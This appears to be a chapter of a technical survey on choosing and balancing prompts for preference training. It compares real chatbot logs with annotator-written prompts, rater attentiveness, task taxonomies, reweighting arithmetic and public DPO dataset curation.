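The way people phrase requests changes much less than what they ask for. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations. Their data separates the task in each opening message from the wording around it. In "can you help me write a poem", the task is to write a poem and the rest is wording. They counted how many distinct tasks and wordings each user had produced after i conversations, and treated two as the same if a program that measures similarity of meaning rated them close enough. For the 2,032 most persistent users, the averages closely fitted two curves:

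$$\text{tasks} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898 \qquad\qquad \text{wordings} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

After 20 conversations, the average user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four ways of asking. Users settled into their own styles, mostly within about five conversations, and did not converge on a common one.

Users tended to reuse words from those first conversations. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everybody else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to early experience, and their statistical model gives each user a separate baseline to allow for people who are simply polite. That probably does not rule out politeness as the explanation. Whether somebody wrote "please" early on does not change over time, so the model cannot cleanly separate the effect of the first conversations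 from a habit the person already had. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot support causal claims.

Fifty more prompts from the same person will add many new tasks but hardly any new phrasing, so a developer who wants varied phrasing needs prompts from more users. The log also over-represents people whose early wording varied more, because they kept using the site for longer.

People can change these habits when they try a new model. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their first GPT-4 prompts differed more from their last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from each other. The weeks after a release may therefore be a good time to collect varied prompts, although some of the variety will come from people testing the new model.

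### Products that ask users to choose

A developer can also have the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers. In battles on the LMSYS site, a visitor asks a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes. The team released 33,000 conversations with votes, from 13,383 users, in addition to the million without votes. The conversations with votes average 1.2 turns, compared with 2.0 in the larger collection. Many voters may have come to test the models with a single question rather than to get something done.

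A vote shows only that one answer was better than the other, and both may be poor. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes. It scored 5.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. When they fine-tuned the same model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models instead, it scored 6.03. They blamed the open models' answers for the lower score and suggested keeping the prompts but generating better answers to them.

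ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but nobody pays them to read carefully, and some may click at random. A company can check its paid annotators by giving them questions whose right answers it knows, but it can't check users this way because they choose the questions.

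Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from models of unequal strength. Let w be the probability that a careful reader prefers the stronger model's answer, averaged over prompts. Each user has an attentiveness η between 0, for someone who chooses by coin toss, and 1, for someone who always judges carefully. The user then picks the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

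If w is 0.74, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times in 50. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then how attentive each user is likely to be. The company discards the votes of the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this on simulated users, with a reward model in place of careful judgment. They created 400 users with 50 comparisons each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained a model on their choices with DPO. In the main experiments, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by one to six percentage points. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

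The method alone can't distinguish a careful user with w at 0.6 from a careless one with an attentiveness of 0.2 and w at 1, because both would pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that w is known and the same for everyone. The assumption holds in their main simulation because each user received a random set of prompts from a public collection.

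Real users ask about different subjects. A user who only asks for the capitals of countries would get equally good answers from both models, choose between them about evenly, and so look inattentive. If the company dropped this user's votes, it would also lose the prompts, and the pool would shift toward questions on which the two models differ. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for prompt content when users' subjects vary this much.

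## How written prompts and real prompts differ

Annotators' prompts tend to be shorter and cleaner than the messages people send to a working chatbot, but there are exceptions, and the size of the gap depends on the datasets compared. Zheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both published statistics comparing their own logs with other datasets, including Open Assistant, which has prompts written by volunteers, and Dolly, which has prompts written by experts. The table gives length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Its last column gives the share of users' messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful.

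| Counted by | Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | People | Tokens per prompt | Languages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Anthropic, 2022 | Hired workers | 143 | 18.9 | 1 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Open Assistant | Volunteers | 13,500 | 36.9 | 35 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | LMSYS battles with votes | Users | 13,383 | 52.3 | 96 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 210,479 | 69.5 | 154 | – |
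| Zhao and colleagues | Dolly | Experts | – | 110.3 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Open Assistant | Volunteers | 13,500 | 33.4 | 11 | 0.53% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ShareGPT | Users | – | 94.5 | 41 | 0.16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users | 210,479 | 69.8 | 65 | 3.08% |
| Zhao and colleagues | WildChat | Users | 204,736 | 295.6 | 68 | 6.05% |

The two sets of counts are hard to combine. Both teams used the same tokenizer and nearly agree on length, but one finds 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and the other finds 65. The teams used different language detection programs. Zhao and colleagues also counted a language in WildChat only if it appeared in more than 100 prompts, and they probably applied a similar rule to the other collections.

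### Length, language and tone

WildChat's prompts average 296 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,609, more than five times the average. A few prompts must therefore be extremely long, and the average does not describe a typical message. For example, if 99 prompts in 100 had 150 tokens and the other was a pasted document of 15,000, the average would be 299 and the standard deviation about 1,480. A rater can compare two answers to a short question in a minute or two, but has to read the whole document before judging a summary of it. A developer who drops such prompts to save money also leaves out much of the work people do with documents.

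Written prompts can be longer than real ones. In the supervised fine-tuning data for InstructGPT, labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens and customers' prompts 153, with medians of 324 and 67. Labelers' prompts were probably longer because of the few-shot format, which includes worked examples. Dolly's prompts are also longer on average than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The length of written prompts depends heavily on what the developer asks the writers to produce.

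A project that recruits volunteers in many countries can be about as multilingual as a log. English accounts for 56% of the turns in Open Assistant and 53% in WildChat, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92% in ShareGPT. The mix of other languages differs, however. Spanish makes up 18% of Open Assistant and 3% of WildChat, while Chinese makes up 4% of Open Assistant and 13% of WildChat. WildChat's users also mix languages within a message, as when someone asks in Chinese how to write a paper's "introduction" and leaves that word in English. An annotator told to write Chinese prompts may not think to do that.

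The difference in tone is more consistent. Except for ShareGPT's public conversations, the logs contain far more harmful messages than the written collections. The 6.05% for WildChat is probably too low. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of users' messages, and only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the 10.46% flagged by at least one tool may be closer to the true figure. They suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

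OpenAI's labels for InstructGPT show the same pattern. Customers supplied four-fifths of the comparison prompts, and labelers marked 6.9% of the comparison prompts as sensitive. They marked only 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts as sensitive, and labelers had written nine-tenths of that set. Hired writers seldom produce sensitive material unless someone asks for it. However, logs cover some kinds of sensitive material much more than others. In WildChat, sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, while the tool flagged only 0.05% of all user messages for self-harm.

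### WildChat's coverage test

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether WildChat contains the kinds of prompts found in other datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the opening prompts of one dataset and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts of another. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. For a training dataset A and a test dataset B, the score is the average negative log-likelihood:

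$$\text{NLL}(A \to B) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_B}\big[\log p_A(x)\big]$$

Here p_A(x) is the probability that the model trained on A assigns to prompt x, and μ_B is the prompt distribution of B. A low score means that the model assigns high probability, on average, to B's prompts. Excluding models trained on the test dataset itself, the WildChat model had the lowest scores on Open Assistant and ShareGPT. Its scores were close to the lowest on Dolly and on Alpaca, a collection of prompts written by a language model.

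This is reasonable evidence that prompts worded like those in the written collections also appear in WildChat, but much weaker evidence that they appear in the right proportions. Suppose a model predicts the wording of medical questions perfectly but assigns them a tenth of their actual probability. Its score on each medical question worsens by log 10, or about 2.3, which is only 0.03 per token for a 70-token prompt. A dataset can therefore score well on this test even if its mix of prompts is far from the target distribution q.

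Size and language may also have helped WildChat. Zhao and colleagues do not mention matching the datasets for size, and Dolly has only 15,011 prompts. Nearly half of Open Assistant is in languages other than English, so a model trained on an English-only dataset such as Dolly or Alpaca is at a disadvantage on it.

A second analysis avoids the size problem by using 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset. The researchers converted the prompts into vectors that represent their meaning and plotted them in two dimensions. WildChat's prompts overlapped almost completely with those of every other dataset and also covered areas that the others didn't. But reducing the vectors to two dimensions distorts the distances between them, so the plot is only a rough check. Neither analysis involves answers or raters, so neither can show that WildChat's prompts make a better assistant.

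### Knowing what the writer wanted

Annotators who rate answers to a stranger's prompt have to guess what the stranger wanted, which they would know if they had written the prompt themselves. For example, one WildChat user typed "make a ceer model paragraph", where "ceer" could be a misspelling of "career" or the initials of an essay format taught at school. Which of two answers is better depends on what the user meant. Zhao and colleagues observe that users' prompts are often not explicit, so answering them well takes more than one exchange.

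OpenAI's labelers marked 5.1% of InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning prompts and 7.9% of its comparison prompts as ambiguous. Labelers and customers contributed prompts to both sets, but in different proportions. If each group's rate was the same in both sets, about 5% of labelers' prompts and 9% of customers' prompts were ambiguous. This estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI changed its labels during the project and did not apply every label to every prompt. In the test set, labelers marked the intent of 7.9% of prompts as unclear. All of these figures include only ambiguity that labelers noticed, so they exclude prompts that a labeler confidently misread.

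A more recent estimate is much higher. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to label 500 questions from WildChat. The model classed more than 75% as underspecified, meaning that they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer, and 377 as having more than one valid answer.

The two estimates measure different things. In the scheme that Kirsten and colleagues use, "Why do people lie?" is underspecified because the answer could be psychological, social or philosophical. Most raters would not call that question unclear, but they would still have to guess about the person asking to choose between a psychological and a philosophical answer, so this broader kind of vagueness also matters for preference comparisons. But 75% is probably too high for WildChat as a whole, because the researchers kept only English questions of 15 to 100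 characters, and longer prompts are likely to give more context. A model also assigned the labels, and the human check that Kirsten and colleagues describe covered their two main experiments, not these questions.

When raters guess wrong about what a user meant, they add errors to the comparisons. If a rater misreads a fifth of the prompts and her choices on those are no better than chance, she agrees with the user 90% of the time at best. Hiring more raters averages out such random errors, but not a misreading that they share. Suppose a user asks for a good book for a long flight but doesn't mention wanting to learn some economics. If three raters all assume the user wants a thriller and choose the same response, their choice passes even a strict agreement filter. Letting raters skip unclear prompts, as OpenAI did, avoids some bad labels but also removes cases where the best response would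 have been a clarifying question.

A user's next message sometimes shows what they wanted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations with follow-ups and found feedback on the model's answer in 30 of the second messages. They define feedback broadly, to include rephrasing a request or asking for missing details. In one example, a user explains that by "house" they meant apartments.

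Users' complaints proved difficult to use in training. Liu and colleagues took prompts whose answers users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on each set of answers, separately for prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Models trained on answers written with the complaint scored higher than those trained on the other answers in three of four cases on MT-Bench, whose questions are short, but lower in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. The researchers suggest that WildBench's instructions are already clear, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow such instructions less closely.

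An annotator's knowledge of her own intent also has limits. Someone who invents a request for help with a broken boiler can tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, but she has no broken boiler, so she can't find out whether the advice works. She may prefer a reassuring answer to one that gives the part number, which a person with a broken boiler would want.

### Does the source of the prompts affect the model?

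Most comparisons of models trained on different prompts change the answers too. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on WildChat with the same settings that others had used to train Vicuna on ShareGPT. Their model scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and Vicuna scored 6.13. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, trained largely on annotators' prompts and comparisons, scored 6.26. The gaps are small and each model learned from different answers, so these scores are not evidence that any one source of prompts is better.

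Zheng and colleagues inferred from a similar comparison that the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M are about as good as those in ShareGPT. Their model trained on OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers scored 6.03, only slightly below the 6.17 of a later Vicuna. But their training set had 33 million tokens and Vicuna's had 370 million, and the answers came from different models. Either difference could have hidden an effect of the prompts.

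In the same study, Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. They drew 20,000 random conversations each from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and had GPT-4o-mini answer all the prompts afresh, so that the source of the answers was constant. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on the results, with five runs for each combination. On WildBench, Mistral scored 56.2 with WildChat's prompts and 49.0 with those from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored 6.37 with the LMSYS prompts and 6.19 with WildChat's. The other two comparisons showed no clear difference.

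In both clear results, the log that resembles the benchmark does better. WildBench's questions come from the same source as WildChat, although the two do not overlap, and annotators wrote MT-Bench to cover question types common on the LMSYS site. This is expected if the match between the training mix μ and the target q matters more than the prompts' general quality. A developer can therefore make either log look better by choosing the benchmark.

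The effect of answers is easier to study, because a researcher can keep the prompts and replace only the answers. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) does this on a large scale with prompts from WildChat. It also introduces RE-WILD, a training mix of 246,750 WildChat conversations with new answers, plus two smaller sets for mathematics and general knowledge. On average across nine benchmarks, RE-WILD did better than strong alternatives, and it did particularly well at chat and instruction following. It is only about 40% the size of the supervised fine-tuning mix in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training. But the two mixes differ in both prompts and answers, so RE-WILD's success cannot be credited to real prompts alone.

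Tulu 3 found in experiments on its own mix that prompts targeting particular skills strongly influenced those skills, and that real queries such as WildChat's were important for general chat. WildChat supplied 100,000 (24%) of the roughly 425,000 prompts selected for preference training. Open Assistant and No Robots, a collection written by expert workers, together supplied 4%. Most of the rest were synthetic or came from datasets for specific tasks. The finding therefore mostly compares real prompts with skill-specific ones, and is weak evidence about open-ended prompts from annotators. Results from the supervised stage are also harder to interpret. WildChat's prompts there came from its GPT-4 conversations, so removing them from a mix would also remove the answers that went with them.

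None of these experiments isolates how the source of prompts affects a reward model, which a developer of preference data would most like to know. To test this, the developer would collect equal numbers of prompts from annotators and users, generate answers to both sets with the same policy, and have the same raters, none of whom had written any of the prompts, compare the answers. The developer would then train one reward model on each set and test both on held-out comparisons of each kind. If each model did better on the kind of prompt it was trained on, the mix of prompts would matter most. If one model did better on both kinds, its training prompts would be more informative. A second version in which annotators rated answers to their own prompts would show how much it helps to know a prompt's intent.

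### Choosing and combining the sources

User traffic is the better source of everyday requests. It contains pasted documents, mixed languages and half-explained problems that annotators rarely invent, and its mix of requests reflects what people needed. On average, logged prompts do not look worse than carefully chosen ones, despite the common objection that logs are full of junk. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, including specificity and creativity, and the averages were 0.314 for WildChat, 0.311 for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.316 for LIMA, a small curated set of instructions. LIMA's prompts were more creative, while the users' prompts were more specific. Zheng and colleagues do acknowledge repeated and low-quality prompts in their logs.

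Written prompts are most useful where users send few prompts of the kind needed, or where it is hard to tell what users meant. Suppose a developer wants 5% of 10,000 rated prompts to be about tax, but only 1% of its traffic is. Counting each of those 100 prompts five times gives tax the right weight in the loss, but the reward model still trains on only 100 different tax questions. Paying accountants to write another 400 adds new questions, and the accountants can judge the answers knowing what they meant to ask.

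This is the best argument for mixing the sources, and *Tulu 3* supports it for targeted prompts. But if accountants write four-fifths of the tax questions in tidy paragraphs, the reward model will learn little about a worried, misspelled message from someone who has just missed a deadline. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping every real tax question they have and basing the written ones on anonymized descriptions of real cases, much as OpenAI did with its waiting-list applications. They should also test the reward model on real and written tax questions separately, because an average over both could hide a failure on the real ones.

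## Task taxonomies and coverage

To tell whether its traffic has too few tax questions, a developer must sort the traffic by kind of request. This requires a list of categories, a label for every prompt in the pool, and a target distribution q to compare with each category's actual share. If a category falls below its target, the developer can give its prompts more weight, search for more of them, or pay people to write them.

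### OpenAI's ten use cases

For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided requests into ten use cases, and its labelers sorted the comparison prompts into these categories. The examples in the table paraphrase ones that OpenAI made up.

| Use case | Share | Median tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
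| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Continue a conversation about cancelling a subscription |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 | Continue a sentence that breaks off |
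| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 | Give the moral of the story below |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | List the course titles in the table below |

OpenAI classified prompts by the task the customer wanted done, not by subject. Questions about the derivative of the sine function and the Statue of Liberty both counted as open question answering, and there were no separate categories for mathematics or code. Nearly half of the prompts fell under generation, which included both rap lyrics and email replies. A 45% quota for generation therefore wouldn't ensure variety, because a developer could fill it entirely with advertising copy.

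The shares also depend on whether one counts prompts or text. Going by OpenAI's average lengths, chat made up 8.4% of the prompts but about 18% of the text, while open questions made up 12.4% of the prompts and about 7% of the text. The share of text probably better reflects how raters spend their time.

OpenAI published these shares without a target to compare them with, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it considered 1.9% enough for extraction.

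### Fixed lists, clusters and tags

A fixed list like OpenAI's lets a developer easily compare this month's prompts with last month's. But the list names only the tasks its writers thought of, and everything else ends up under "other", where a target is of little use.

Zheng and colleagues instead derived their categories from the data. To form the 20 clusters mentioned earlier, they removed messages under 32 or over 1,536 characters and converted the rest into vectors that represent their meaning. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that starts with a chosen number of centers. It assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Finally, GPT-4 summarized the topic of each group from the 100 messages nearest its center.

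This method can reveal a kind of request that nobody expected, but it is poor at finding rare kinds. K-means tends to place several centers in a large, varied group and none in a small one. Five of the 20 clusters concerned coding and software, and three contained unsafe requests, which a developer would sort further by type of harm. An average cluster holds 5% of the messages, so a task as rare as extraction would probably not get its own. The length limits make this worse. A quarter of InstructGPT's extraction prompts had 390 tokens or more, around 1,500 characters of English, so a similar filter would remove roughly a quarter of them before clustering. The clusters also change when the algorithm runs on new data, which makes it hard to set a lasting target for any of them.

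In a third approach, open tagging, a language model labels each prompt in its own words, with as many labels as the prompt needs. One prompt might receive "translation", "Spanish" and "rental contract". Someone then has to merge tags that mean the same thing, such as "data extraction" and "information extraction", before the counts are usable. Alibaba's Qwen team used one such tagger, InsTag, to select instructions for Qwen2 by diversity and complexity. Chalkidis lists two further criteria, semantic richness and "intent completeness", and adds that the team then made the chosen instructions more complex.

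These criteria favor unusual, fully specified prompts, but real prompts are often neither. Selecting for new tags overrepresents rare tasks, and selecting for complete intent probably drops many of the short, vague questions that Kirsten and colleagues found to be common in WildChat. The resulting set may suit a developer who wants to teach a model new skills, but it does not match what users send.

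Tags and clusters are most useful for finding out what kinds of requests are in a prompt pool, while a fixed list of categories is most useful for counting them. A developer can repeat the tagging or clustering every few months and add a category to the list when a new kind of request becomes common.

### Correcting a shortfall

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, of which 190 are extraction prompts and 9,810 are not. Extraction's share is 1.9%, the same as in InstructGPT, and the developer wants to raise it to 10%.

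The cheapest correction is to reweight them. The developer multiplies the loss on each prompt by w(c) = q(c)/μ(c), the target share of the prompt's category c divided by its actual share. In the notation used earlier for the reward model's loss, this gives

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,w(c(x))\,\ell(x) = \sum_c q(c)\,\bar{\ell}_c$$

where c(x) is the category of prompt x and ℓ̄ with the subscript c is the average loss within category c. Each extraction prompt gets a weight of 0.10/0.019, or about 5.3, and each of the others 0.90/0.981, or about 0.92. Every category now counts as much as the developer intended.

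Unequal weights make an average noisier, because it depends more heavily on a few prompts. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{190 \times 5.26^2 + 9{,}810 \times 0.917^2} \approx 7{,}400$$

The formula assumes that the loss varies about equally in both groups. The effective sample of 7,400, a loss of about a quarter, is for the whole pool, which still contains only 190 extraction prompts. If 120 of them came from one recruiter pulling job titles out of CVs, reweighting would give that recruiter's prompts the weight of about 630. Reweighting works much better for small corrections, such as raising a category from 9% to 10%, which leaves an effective sample of about 9,990.

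Extraction prompts make up 1.9% of raw prompts, so the developer needs to sample about 52,600 to get 1,000 different ones. It has to label all of them but needs comparisons only for the 10,000 it keeps. Collecting that many raw prompts is easy for a popular chat product but may be impossible for a young one. InstructGPT's whole training set for comparisons had 33,207 prompts.

The remaining option is to have people write 810 new extraction prompts and drop 810 of the others to keep the total at 10,000. Keeping all the existing prompts would require 900 new ones, because each addition also enlarges the pool. Extraction prompts take a lot of work to write, since each needs a table or an article to extract something from. InstructGPT's extraction prompts averaged 304 tokens, compared with 89 for open questions.

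These calculations assume correct labels, and label errors distort rare categories the most. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of extraction prompts and mislabels 2% of the others as extraction. It finds 171 of the 190 real extraction prompts and adds 196 false ones, so the developer counts 367, a share of 3.7%, and sets the weight at 2.7 instead of 5.3. More than half of the extra weight goes to prompts that aren't extraction. After reweighting, real extraction prompts make up 4.8% of the weighted pool, less than half the target. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would reveal the problem in a few hours.

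### Prompts written to a grid

If a task is too rare or too new to appear in traffic, a developer can plan the missing prompts by combining items from several lists, such as tasks, topics, personas (the kinds of people who might be asking) and formats. One combination might be extraction, housing law, a tenant and a table. The writer could then paste in a rental agreement and ask for a table of every deadline in it.

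A grid of 12 tasks, 50 topics, 20 personas and five formats has 60,000 cells, more than most developers would pay people to fill. But developers seldom need every combination of all four. If each pair of entries from different lists needs to occur together at least once, such as every topic with every persona and every task with every format, 1,000 well-chosen cells are enough. That is the minimum, because there are 50 × 20 = 1,000 pairs of topic and persona. The tasks and formats can be distributed across those same cells to cover the remaining pairs.

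Equal coverage still does not match the target distribution, because filling every cell of the grid once gives a nurse's question about medication the same weight as a nurse's question about medieval falconry. Drawing each entry independently at its real frequency only partly helps, because people's roles are correlated with what they ask about. Suppose nurses send 5% of prompts and 4% of prompts are about medication. Independent draws would make 0.2% of the prompts nurses' questions about medication. If nurses send half of all medication questions, the true share is 2%, ten times as high. A developer with any traffic should estimate the common combinations from it and use the grid for the rest.

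Either people or models can write the prompts for each cell. OpenAI used a simple version of this approach for InstructGPT, giving people user-based briefs to write from. A person can point out that a cell makes no sense, while a model will usually write a prompt for it anyway. But models do the work at a tiny fraction of the cost, which leaves the budget for human comparisons of the answers. Models also tend to copy the cell's description into the prompt, producing openings like "As a tenant seeking information about housing law" that real tenants rarely use. Raters need a separate button for rejecting such prompts.

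Developers say little about whether they build preference prompts this way. In the closest statement Chalkidis quotes, Google's report on the first Gemma models mentions separate prompt sets for capabilities such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety, but this refers to supervised fine-tuning.

### Labelling and curating public preference data

Public datasets give a better view of what a labelled pool looks like. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) labelled five open collections of preference pairs used for DPO. They used the Magpie toolset, with Llama-3.3-70B as the annotator, to assign each prompt to one of 12 task categories, estimate its difficulty, and rate its "input quality" (how clear, specific and well structured it was) from very poor to excellent.

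One of the five collections consists only of code. The others had these shares for the larger categories and a few of the small ones:

| Task | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 37.6% | 49.1% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Coding and debugging | 12.4% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
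| Reasoning | 9.1% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

The share of prompts devoted to a task can be misleading when datasets differ in size. ORPO has the highest share of mathematics prompts, but TuluDPO has more of them, about 45,600 to ORPO's 12,800, because it contains 272,898 pairs to ORPO's 44,218. Djuhera and colleagues observe that TuluDPO produced better results in mathematics, and suggest that the number of prompts matters more than their share. Their scores only partly support this, since models trained on TuluDPO did better on MATH, a set of competition problems, but models trained on ORPO did better on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

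The model rated the quality of over 75% of prompts as good or excellent in every collection except HelpSteer, where 35% were average or worse, often because they lacked context or left the user's intent unclear. HelpSteer draws largely on ShareGPT's conversations with real users, so a developer who keeps only good and excellent prompts may be removing ordinary users' prompts along with the bad ones.

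The researchers then built their own mix, UltraMix, from all five collections. They kept a pair only if its prompt was of good or excellent quality and not very easy, and if a separate reward model also scored the dataset's preferred answer higher. In the four general collections, the model scored the other answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. The researchers also dropped pairs whose preferred answer scored low compared with others in the same collection. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 pairs.

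That first mix narrowly beat TuluDPO on average but did worse at coding and at following precise instructions. When the researchers compared its task shares with TuluDPO's, they concluded that their filters had removed too much information seeking and reasoning. They added 17,000 pairs, particularly in mathematics and code, and then 3,000 more in information seeking and reasoning, for which they accepted prompts of average quality. Their general recipe flags a task as underrepresented if

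$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(c) < (1-\tau)\,\pi_{\text{all}}(c)$$

where π is the share of task c in the new mix or in all the source collections together, and τ is the shortfall they tolerate. With τ at 0.2, for example, a task that makes up 10% of the sources triggers a correction when it drops below 8% of the mix.

The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models of one to eight billion parameters on each dataset and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks. UltraMix gave the highest average for all eight models, 1.1 to 2.5 points above TuluDPO. For one version of Llama 3.1, the average rose from 53.96 to 56.04.

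This is good evidence that careful selection can beat a larger dataset on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that balancing the tasks was responsible. The last step added 3,000 pairs and raised every model's average by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which the researchers credit to the added instruction-following examples. But UltraFeedback's share of the mix fell from 9.2% to 4.4% in the same step, which 3,000 new pairs among 190,000 cannot explain, so other pairs must have changed too. The shortfall in the first mix that prompted this step may also be much smaller than it appeared, because one table in the paper puts information seeking at 48.6% of TuluDPO while the full breakdown gives 38.3%. The researchers also adjusted the recipe after seeing its scores and then reported results on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the final version's scores somewhat.

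When applied to all prompts together, the cutoff for low-scoring answers can remove whole kinds of request while appearing to remove bad answers. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss does not make a reward model's scores comparable across prompts. An answer about tax law may score lower than a poem because the model gives lower scores to everything about tax law. Such a cutoff might have unbalanced the first mix.

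The recipe's target is also just the average of five existing collections. If all five neglect editing, as they seem to, the check will not detect the gap. The benchmarks would not reveal it either, since they test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following but not editing, advice or role-play. The researchers left language out of their recipe because earlier work had found little connection between language and performance, but a test in English can hardly show what a model loses from having few prompts in Hindi.

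### What a task label leaves out

Two prompt pools with identical task shares can still produce different assistants. A request to summarize a contract, translate it into Spanish and lay it out as a table contains three tasks, but a scheme with one label per prompt records only one. Task labels also omit most of what makes a request demanding, such as its length, its tone, or how much the user has left unsaid.

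OpenAI recorded some properties of prompts separately from their use case. Its labelers marked 26.3% of the comparison prompts used for training as containing explicit constraints other than safety rules, such as a word limit, and 7.7% as asking for an opinion. Neither property is limited to one use case. A developer could therefore meet every target in the table of use cases and still have hardly any prompts that set a word limit. The reward model would then be trained on little evidence of how much raters mind when an answer ignores one.

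Each new dimension of labels divides the pool into smaller cells with noisier counts, so adding more is not always better. A practical test is whether the reward model predicts human choices about equally well throughout a category. If it is right 75% of the time on information seeking overall but only 60% on questions about benefits claims, those questions should have their own category. If accuracy hardly varies, splitting the category gains little. Large categories should be checked first, and information seeking alone covers about half of the prompts in two of the collections above.

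### Demand, stakes and weakness

A developer also has to decide what share of the prompts each task should get. The obvious choice is to match the task's share of real requests. That share is easy to measure and hard to manipulate, but tasks missing from the logs will also be missing from the prompts. Matching requests also gives errors the same weight regardless of severity, so a poor limerick counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

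The developer can correct for the second problem by multiplying each task's share of demand by how serious a bad answer would be. Suppose questions about medication make up 2% of requests and mistakes on them are ten times as serious as mistakes elsewhere. Their share of the target becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.98), or about 17%. Somebody has to choose the factor of ten, because it can't be read off a log. A hospital, a regulator and a company selling subscriptions would probably choose different numbers. Chalkidis found that developers set the aims of this kind of training with little outside involvement. He also cites Obi and colleagues, who found that the values expressed in preference datasets mostly concern acquiring information and much less often well-being or civic life.

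A third approach is to collect prompts where the model is weak, as the UltraMix researchers did when their first mix fell behind on code. This directs money to where it might help, but weakness alone is a poor reason to choose a prompt. A model may be bad at composing palindromes, but few people need that skill. More comparisons also won't fix some weaknesses, because the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

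The three considerations fit together once the developer separates the mix it wants the model to handle well from the mix it should pay for. Let v be the importance of a task, which is demand multiplied by stakes, and suppose the reward model's error on that task falls as a/√n with the number of prompts n, where a is larger for tasks that are harder to learn. Minimizing the total of v·a/√n over all tasks, for a fixed number of prompts, gives

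$$n_c \propto (v_c\,a_c)^{2/3}$$

If two tasks are equally learnable but one matters eight times as much, it should get only four times as many prompts, because each further prompt on the same task adds less. The best training pool therefore spreads prompts more evenly across tasks than the target q does, and the developer can restore the intended proportions with weights. The exponent in the formula depends on how fast errors fall as data grows, which a developer can estimate by training on a quarter, a half and all of its data. The formula ignores any benefit that prompts for one task bring to another. If instruction-following examples help with mathematics and code, as Djuhera and colleagues believe, they deserve a larger share than the formula gives them.

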